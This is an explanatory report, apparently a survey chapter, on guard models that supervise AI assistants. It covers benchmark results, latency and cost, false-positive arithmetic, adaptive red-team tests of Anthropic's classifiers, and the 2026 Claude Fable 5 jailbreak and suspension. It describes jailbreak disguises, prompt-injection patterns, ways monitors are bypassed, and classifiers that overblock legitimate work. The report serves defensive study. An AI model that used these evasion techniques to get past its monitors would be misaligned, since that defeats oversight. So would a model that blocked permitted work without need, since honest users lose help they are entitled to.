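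The survey measures security in two ways. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the guard lets through. The attack success rate is the share that get past the guard and draw a harmful answer from the assistant. Suppose 100 customers try a jailbreak on the shop's assistant. If the guard lets 10 through and the assistant refuses eight of those, the pass rate is 10% and the attack success rate is 2%. The shop cares about the 2%, but that figure applies only to this pair of models. Testers can measure a pass rate without any assistant, so comparisons of many guards usually have to rely on it.

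### How BELLS-O tests guards

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons so far, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. It measures detection, false positives, delay and price, and none of its authors works for a company that sells guards. Some of the systems are specialised guards, trained to recognise unsafe text or attacks. The others are general models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all given the same short instruction to judge whether a text was harmful. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's constitution-trained classifiers because other operators can't install them.

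The first dataset has 1,100 plainly harmful requests in 11 categories, from cyber attacks to self-harm, and 300 plainly harmless ones. In most categories, the researchers wrote 30% of the harmful requests, took 40% from earlier collections and generated the rest with an uncensored model. They left out borderline cases. A second dataset pairs requests with answers, so that guards can judge replies.

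An early run suggested that using a model to write test data can inflate a related model's score. A small model from the company Mistral scored about 97% and won by a wide margin, but the uncensored model that wrote the synthetic prompts was also built on a Mistral model. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the small model was recognising the related model's style. They had a model from outside the test paraphrase the synthetic prompts, and the small model's score fell to 94% while the other scores barely moved. A team that generates practice attacks with one company's model could overrate that company's guard in the same way.

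For jailbreaks, the researchers took 720 of the requests and disguised each in up to nine ways, using 13 techniques that included encoding the text, translating it into a rare language, adding a role-play story and burying the request among harmless questions. 100 of the requests were harmless, so a guard that flags a disguised version of one is making a mistake. The researchers also added 9,069 prompts from a tool that combines several disguises, two public collections of jailbreaks and two of prompt injections.

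### Plainly harmful requests

The table gives results for seven of the systems. Delay and price are for checking requests one at a time:

| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful replies flagged | Delay | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
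| Ministral 3B (general) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| Llama Guard 4 (specialised) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (specialised) | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised guards and the best general models performed about equally well at detection, with no significant difference between them. The median specialised guard was about five times as fast as the median general model. Price depended more on how the operator runs the model. Qwen3Guard costs $0.13 per 1,000 requests when it processes them one at a time, but a busy operator could process many together for $0.004 per 1,000.

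An operator's settings can matter as much as the choice of product. Qwen3Guard's detection rate is 94.9% if its "controversial" label for requests counts as a flag, and 82.3% if it doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 74.0% of harmful requests and 91.3% of harmful replies, but a longer instruction than the shared one might have changed both figures.

False-positive rates depend on which harmless messages the testers choose. Llama Guard 4 flagged 2% of harmless messages in the BELLS-O test, which may be partly because the researchers deliberately chose unambiguous requests. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) reports that it flagged 43% of 520 harmless prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, and in Huang and colleagues' test it flagged about 36% of harmless messages. A shop should therefore test a guard on its own customers' messages, including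 angry ones.

### Disguised requests and prompt injections

Disguises changed the ranking. The figures below are averages across the jailbreak collections and across the prompt-injection collections:

| Model | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless requests in disguise flagged | Injections flagged | Harmless prompts in injection tests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
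| PIGuard (specialised) | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the best jailbreak detection among the general models, at 90.5%, but also flagged 15.9% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of these harmless requests, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Waibl and colleagues explain that specialised detectors react to the form of an attack, while general models are better at working out what is being requested. For example, a customer might ask a shop's assistant to play a manager explaining the returns policy to a trainee, which is harmless even though the role play resembles a jailbreak.

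The comparison depends partly on this choice of labels. Few of the shop's honest customers will write in code or invent a role play, so the shop might accept a guard that blocks all such messages. Lakera Guard's 81.9% would then overstate the harm to ordinary customers, although the guard also flagged 20.3% of the plain harmless requests.

Reacting to the form of a text seems to help catch prompt injection, because an instruction to ignore earlier text and print a certain word is an attack on the assistant even if the word is harmless. The researchers asked the general models to look for harm, not injection, and note that a more specific question might narrow the gap. A shop using a general model should therefore ask it about the shop's specific concern, such as whether a receipt contains instructions addressed to an AI system.

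When the researchers disguised harmful requests by drawing words as pictures made of keyboard characters, 17 of the 19 models flagged fewer than half of them. PIGuard flagged under 7% of harmful requests hidden among harmless questions. Every request that a guard misses counts towards its pass rate, but one that the assistant can't read either may do no damage.

Newer and larger general models mostly flagged fewer harmless requests but didn't catch more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless requests in disguise, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and caught about as many attacks. An operator can't assume that the model with the best general reputation is the best supervisor.

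The most important limit of BELLS-O is that its attacks don't change in response to failure, while a customer whose jailbreak fails can reword it and try again. BELLS-O also leaves out attacks spread over several messages, real customer traffic and the actions of AI agents. A guard could score well and still approve the £240 refund, since none of the tests involve judging a payment. Yang's collection of proposed actions is closer to such a test, though it contains actions such as deleting databases rather than refunds.

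### Applying a written policy

A refund desk needs a supervising model that can apply the shop's own rules, but BELLS-O covers fixed categories of harm. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply a policy supplied with the conversation. Each of its 1,000 conversations came with three policies of increasing difficulty, and models had to list every rule broken in the conversation.

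The easiest policies have about 16 rules, and a model can judge each rule separately. Policies at the next level add exceptions and conditions and average 29 rules. At the shop, an exception might allow a late refund if staff had recorded a promise on the order. A condition might require a manager's approval if the customer had already received three refunds that year. The hardest policies average 33 rules and use invented terms, so models have to learn the concepts from the policy itself.

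The strictest score is the exact match, which counts a conversation only if the model lists all the broken rules and no others. A typical conversation breaks about six. Zhang and colleagues also use a more forgiving score, the rule matching rate, which averages the results at four thresholds: 100%, 90%, 80% and 70%. At a threshold t, a conversation counts as correct if:

larger of (rules missed, rules wrongly listed) ≤ (1 − t) × rules actually broken, rounded down

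When a conversation has six broken rules, the 100% and 90% thresholds allow no mistakes, while the 80% and 70% thresholds allow one missed rule and one wrongly listed rule. A model that makes both mistakes passes two of the four thresholds and scores 50% for that conversation.

GPT-5.5 had the best average rule matching rate, at 54.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 52.9%. The exact-match scores show how much the exceptions hurt:

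| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

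These figures are not detection rates, because a supervising model that finds five of six broken rules would still block the conversation, although its log would be incomplete. Some apparent mistakes may also be errors in the answer key. Other AI models voted on the correct answers, and experts who checked a sample agreed with those answers a little over 90% of the time. Even so, the drop from the first column to the second should worry a shop whose decisions often depend on a single exception.

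Asking OpenAI's safeguard model about one rule at a time raised its exact-match score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. But this takes about 29 questions per conversation instead of one, and someone must first work out which exceptions belong with which rule. The GOV.UK Chat team chose a single call for its output check. The SafePyramid results suggest that a single call can work with a strong model and separate rules, but a small guard model probably needs the questions split up when a policy is full of exceptions.

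With separate rules, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. With exceptions, they often relied on one phrase that seemed to fit and ignored evidence that the exception did not apply. In the shop, a model might read the word "promised" and allow the late refund even though staff had recorded no promise. A dishonest customer who knew the exception's wording could try to cause this mistake.

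More reasoning helped most with the harder policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from low to its highest increased its rule matching rate by 5.5 percentage points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on those with invented terms. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of cases, and the scores exclude those cases. A shop would need a fallback for refusals and for times when the supervising model is unavailable.

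### Where the delay comes from

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, break down the customer's wait when separate models check the message and the reply:

total wait = input check + assistant + output check + 2 × network time

Network time counts twice because the text has to travel to each check and back. Khatri and colleagues cite measurements of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. The kind of check explains much of this range:

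| Check | Time added |
|---|---|
| Text patterns and similarity rules on the message (Slater) | 11–15 ms |
| Qwen3Guard on the message or reply (Waibl and colleagues) | 130–190 ms |
| gpt-oss-120b on the message or reply (Waibl and colleagues) | 720–760 ms |
| GPT-5.2 on the message or reply (Waibl and colleagues) | 1,040–1,120 ms |
| GPT-4o on the message and reply together (Slater) | 900–1,200 ms |

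The Qwen3Guard times exclude network time because the researchers ran it on their own hardware, while the gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2 times include it.

An operator can shorten the wait by running the input check while the assistant writes its reply. The customer then waits only for the slower of the two:

total wait = larger of (input check, assistant) + output check

Suppose the shop's assistant takes 2,000 milliseconds to reply. If GPT-5.2 checks the customer's message before the assistant starts and the reply after it finishes, the customer waits 1,040 + 2,000 + 1,120 = 4,160 milliseconds. Running the input check in parallel with the assistant cuts this to 3,120. With Qwen3Guard, the wait is 2,320 milliseconds in sequence and 2,130 in parallel, plus any network time. Choosing the faster guard saves more time than running the slower one in parallel. If the assistant can make payments, a parallel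 setup must hold them until the input check has finished.

Long texts take longer to check. PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on five of the six collections in its test but 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contains long jailbreaks copied from the internet. A supervising model that rereads a twenty-message conversation will be slower than these averages suggest.

Customers may hardly notice the delay from the checks if the assistant is already slow. *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, a small experiment zihaoliu published on a personal blog, found that model checks before and after each answer added a median of 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%. The difference was not statistically significant.

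Khatri and colleagues propose replacing the second model with a small classifier trained to read the assistant's internal activations, the numbers the assistant computes while processing a prompt. The classifier ran in under a millisecond, while a reply typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. A shop that rents its assistant usually has no access to the activations. The researchers tested the method on only one assistant and have not yet evaluated how well it withstands attackers.

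### What the checks cost to run

At BELLS-O prices, one input check on each of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations would cost about $0.64 a day with gpt-oss-120b and $4.93 with GPT-5.2. Real checks would cost more because BELLS-O's test prompts are short. In the SafePyramid test, a case and its policy together average between 1,600 and 4,300 tokens, depending on the level. Rechecking the whole conversation after every message would multiply the cost further.

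Operators sometimes put a cheap check in front of an expensive one to save money. Slater built a system in which simple rules screen each message and GPT-4o checks any reply that follows. The rules blocked 53% of attacks before the assistant received them. But blocking attacks early would save the shop very little, because 9,980 of its 10,000 daily conversations are harmless and would still need the expensive check. The shop would save much more with a cheap check that clears harmless conversations, as the first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' classifier does.

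### When manipulation is rare

Suppose a supervising model detects 95% of manipulation attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 are manipulative:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 9%. The general formula, with d for the detection rate, f for the false-positive rate and p for the share of conversations that are manipulative, is:

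share of flags that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% catches 40 more manipulators, but the share of flags that are correct stays at about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to 49%.

This makes the 0.0% false-positive rates in BELLS-O less reassuring. They come from 300 harmless requests, and Waibl and colleagues report a 95% interval with an upper limit of 1.3%. At that rate, the supervising model would wrongly flag about 13,000 of the million conversations. Calculated the same way, the upper limit would fall to 0.1% only if a supervising model handled about 3,800 harmless requests without flagging any.

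Email security companies have the same problem, because they delete or quarantine whatever they flag. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* reports a test of 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails that imitate hard cases. When the company required 99% of flags to be correct, most models caught only a small fraction of the attacks. The test shows how much detection an operator may have to give up to make false alarms rare, although it used emails rather than conversations with an assistant, and Abnormal sells email security.

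### Work that the benchmarks leave out

Reviewing the 10,940 flags at two minutes each would take staff about 365 hours. That time would cost far more than the model, since gpt-oss-120b would check the million messages for about $64 at BELLS-O prices. If the shop instead blocked every flagged conversation without review, it would block 9,990 honest customers, and if one in ten complained, staff would have about 1,000 complaints to answer. The two minutes and the one in ten are invented, and an operator can replace them with figures from a short trial.

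Writing and revising rules also takes time. Slater automated this by having GPT-4 Turbo write a new rule whenever GPT-4o caught a harmful reply. Each rule took about two seconds to write in the background, without making customers wait. Over 520 attacks, the system wrote about 240 rules, which blocked an average of 4.4% of harmless prompts. Staff can review the rules on a dashboard and switch off bad ones, so the automation replaces some of the writing with reviewing. A shop would also have to check each new rule against its refund policy, because the model writing the rules may not have been given that policy.

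Operators need to retest when a supplier changes the model, because they might not otherwise notice that the new version misses more attacks. In BELLS-O, GPT-5.4 flagged 86.4% of jailbreaks, down from 90.5% for GPT-5.2, although it also flagged fewer harmless requests.

Running the test again is cheap, since one pass of GPT-5.2 over the 1,400 plain requests cost $0.69. Most of the work is in preparing the test, because two of the researchers had to approve each request and settle their disagreements. The shop would have to do the same with its own refund conversations, and correct the expected verdicts whenever it changed a rule.

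## Do supervising models hold against people who keep trying?

A fixed test such as BELLS-O tries each prompt once, but a customer who wants money from the shop can keep changing her story. In adaptive testing, attackers also change their attempts after seeing how the defence responds. Defences can do much worse in these tests, as the strongest guard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study did once a model could revise the attacks.

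### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose every attempt has the same chance, p, of getting past both the supervising model and the assistant, and that one result has no effect on the next. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

chance of a success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
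| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If a system stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, about 92% of people who try 50 times would get through at least once. The real figure could be lower, because repeating a message helps little if the supervising model gives the same verdict each time. It could also be higher, because people learn from refusals and can settle on whichever kind of attack works, while the 95% is an average over many kinds.

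*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report that The Star republished, describes testers who asked an AI system how to make a lethal mixture. The system refused. The testers then used software to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe.

People who run adaptive tests therefore often report how many hours or attempts the first success took. The shop can compare that effort with what an attacker stands to gain. Hardly anyone would spend 30 hours to get an £80 refund, which works out at under £3 an hour, but someone might spend 30 hours on a script that a thousand other customers can paste in.

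The shop can also use ordinary software to limit the number of attempts. If it sends an order to staff after three flagged messages, a customer with a 1% chance of succeeding per attempt has about a 3% chance overall. The shop should count attempts per order, because a customer who starts a new conversation still needs a real order number. The limit doesn't stop a shared script that works on the first attempt.

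### The first constitution-trained classifiers

Sharma and colleagues ran a large adaptive test of their constitution-trained classifiers. They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than every bad answer. They reasoned that a person without expertise needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. The paper's illustrative model assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, and that the steps are independent. Over ten steps, the attacker would get ten detailed answers only 0.6% of the time.

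That reasoning doesn't apply to refunds, because a dishonest customer needs only one approval. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would not count as successful in the weapons test, but it would be enough to get a refund.

Sharma and colleagues added harmless text to the synthetic examples generated from the constitution, to reduce false positives. They also added new attacks that a model generated from descriptions of known ones, including attacks spread over several messages. They then trained two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message, and its training examples include attempts to agree on a code with the assistant. The output classifier scores, after every token of the reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and a high enough score cuts the reply off.

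The output classifier's training gradually shifted from judging each token's score separately to judging the highest score so far. This matches how the system works in practice, where one high score permanently ends the reply.

For the adaptive test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers told them how the system was built and let most of them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

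None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, even at half detail, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining reports. The choice of questions mattered, since only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest. A shop that tests only one kind of refund request could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well its supervising model works.

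Many of the best reports relied more on weaknesses in the grading than in the classifiers. They contained long or loosely relevant answers that scored points but were less useful than an unguarded model's. One report seemed to succeed completely, but the researchers found that the classifier had worked and a fault in the installation was sending users up to 128 more tokens after it flagged a reply. A shop should therefore test its finished system, including the connection to the refund tool, and not just the supervising model.

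The prototype in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no public service could accept. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper and less sensitive version, but tested it differently:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | People who could revise their attempts | A fixed set of jailbreak prompts |
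| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Over 95% of prompts blocked, compared with 14% without classifiers |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |

The low refusal rate and the thousands of hours of attacks therefore come from tests of different systems. The later version also increased the cost of running the assistant by 23.7%. Its test used a fixed set of prompts, so nobody could retry after a failed attack. The test was still harder than most, because the researchers removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training and included kinds of attack that were missing from the classifiers' training data.

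Sharma and colleagues also measured the effect of each part of the prototype, a breakdown the Government Digital Service has not published for GOV.UK Chat. They reran a random tenth of the prompts from the human test with different safeguards. The success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for the ordinary assistant. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safety training because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers. On these prompts the classifiers reduced the success rate far more than the assistant's own training did, although an assistant from 2024 is weak evidence about a current one.

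Later attackers did better. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, states that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers. The 113 reports contained none, so the summary probably refers to another round of testing.

### Judging the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the first design because attackers had got past it with scattered questions and disguised answers. Their exchange classifier checks the user's message alone, then checks the reply in batches as the assistant writes it, along with the conversation so far. A hidden request often becomes recognisable once the assistant starts to answer it.

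Disguises make the assistant's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a difficult science exam, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of these attacks. This loss of accuracy protects against someone who needs accurate chemistry, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that the large difference between the two scores suggests other attacks could reduce accuracy less. The shop doesn't get this protection, because a badly written approval still releases the money.

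Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the first design and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much.

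The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair. It uses a larger model to follow the reply in every conversation, and nearly all conversations are harmless.

### The cascade and the probes

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used their two-stage design, or cascade, which sends only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate classifier. The small first-stage classifier still accounted for about 77% of the computation because it ran on every exchange.

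They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. Like Khatri and colleagues' classifier, the probe reads the assistant's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into that range. The assistant has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one openly available model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

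Training the probe is harder than running it. The training data label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences. A probe trained in the obvious way would learn to flag those sentences too. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag. They also gave most weight in training to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest, so that it wasn't penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. In tests on stored jailbreaks, each change reduced successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

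In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system decides whether to refuse by combining their raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This supports the earlier point about shared failures, because the probe works from different information. A shop that rents its assistant would have to ask its supplier for a probe.

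The paper compares all four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 40-fold reduction in computation, compares the final system with the researchers' own exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the first design. The final system still uses more computation than having no supervising model, but Anthropic puts the increase at only roughly 1% of what it takes to run the assistant.

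For an operator, the final system's low refusal rate matters more than its improvement over earlier designs. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, without letting it block anyone, and it flagged 0.05%. They compare this with the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper, but their own version of that older design refused only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the rate fell by about a third, and the two designs in between refused less than the final one.

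### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an undefended model. These results are much stronger evidence than a fixed test of any size, because the attackers could win money and learn from failed attempts.

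The final system's lower cost is well established, but the evidence that it is more robust than its predecessors is weaker, because it rests on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first design, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 in that many attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. More testing could change the ranking by robustness.

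Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who they are. Paid testers found none for the two-stage cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did for the version without probes, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic developed these classifiers, chose the target questions and designed the grading, and all of the paper's authors work there. Outside attackers took part, but an independent body might have set different questions or a lower bar for success. According to Anthropic, tests by British and American government teams found that planted instructions could mislead some of its early classifiers. The teams also found a universal jailbreak, which led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that one flaw. A supervising model can therefore be manipulated even when its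 only function is to detect manipulation.

All these results concern weapons information, which is much easier to tell apart from ordinary requests than a dishonest refund claim is. The shop therefore can't use Anthropic's figures to predict how long a refund classifier would withstand attacks. To find out, the shop would have to write its own constitution, train or buy a classifier that applies it, and pay people to attack that classifier.

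### What government testers have found

The most recent large independent findings come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, but every system the Institute tested still had some vulnerability.

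In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's red-team lead credits this 40-fold increase to targeted investment by companies, for instance in separate classifiers around the model, and not to more capable models. The increase is unrelated to the 40-fold saving in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The protection was also narrow. With one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers to certain biological misuse requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A supplier's defences against weapons questions may therefore not protect an operator's refund tool.

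More recent results support the same conclusion. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By May, its red team had also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours, according to the New York Times. Having to spend that long would deter a bored customer but not a criminal group.

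### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Two AI models went offline in June 2026 because of a dispute over how much resistance to manipulation is enough. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Classifiers were meant to make Fable 5 safe for the public. CyberScoop reported that testers attacked Fable 5 for 1,000 hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, while Anthropic has said thousands of hours.

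Within days, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The US government acted on a different report, from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

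Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a scramble inside the White House after Amazon's warning. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign staff. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that officials argued foreign adversaries could use the models' capabilities against the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

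Three days later, Axios reported that one way to end the dispute would be to make sure that nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, but added that "perfect jailbreak resistance may be impossible" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough. It is therefore unclear whether the government ever made unbreakable safeguards a formal condition.

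No developer could have met such a condition. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the AI Security Institute's tests support the claim. Its stated strategy was to ensure that jailbreaks were either narrow or took a lot of resources to develop, and to watch for those that worked. Anthropic had started keeping customer data for 30 days for this purpose, which some customers disliked.

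Anthropic considers the Amazon bypass minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, an attacker could have got everything the bypass provided from other models.

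The company also argues that the bypass reached only requests that were probably harmless. It sets its classifiers to block a band of such requests, called a safety margin, so that a small failure lets some of these through before anything dangerous. For Fable 5 it made the margin wider than ever before. The shop could create a margin by holding every refund that depends on a photograph, even though most photographs are genuine. A customer who talked her way past that check would still face the limits on amount and date.

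Many security specialists agreed that the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and examined Amazon's findings, joined dozens of others in an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to people defending computer systems outweighed the risk. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

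Others took the bypass more seriously. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, pointed out that Anthropic had sold the model as safe because of its restrictions and that someone had got round them almost at once. The Amazon findings can support this view. The classifiers were supposed to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and they didn't. The answers were harmless on this occasion, but that depended on what the researchers asked for and on what other models could already do. Outsiders had little to judge by because, according to a PBS interview at the time, hardly any details of Amazon's findings were public.

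### Wider blocking after the return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. But the 99% figure covers only one known technique. Like any fixed test result, it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques, and someone trying to get past the classifier would start with one of those.

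The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic has not published how many more. After the return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding flaws, which remain in the software whether or not a model is allowed to look for them. Her objection applies to any operator that responds to a bypass by blocking more, because the new restriction affects honest users every day, even though the attacker who prompted it may have moved on.

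An operator can reverse some overblocking by retraining its classifier. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and its classifier couldn't yet separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. Over several weeks, staff consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests but gave no detection rate. The classifier still blocks professional research in fields such as virology.

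When one of these classifiers flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model and tells the user. The classifier therefore also acts as a coordinator, and a false positive does less harm than it would if the system refused the request. The shop could send flagged conversations to a version of its assistant that has no refund tool. That version could still help an honest customer track her parcel or answer her questions about the returns policy, but it couldn't issue a refund however long a dishonest customer argued.

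The episode also prompted Anthropic to look for a way to decide which bypasses deserve an urgent response. In July, it published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. They can raise the resulting level if it seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it.

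The first of these scores depends on when the assessment is made. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. Anthropic bases its view of the Amazon bypass on this reasoning. Critics may reasonably want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

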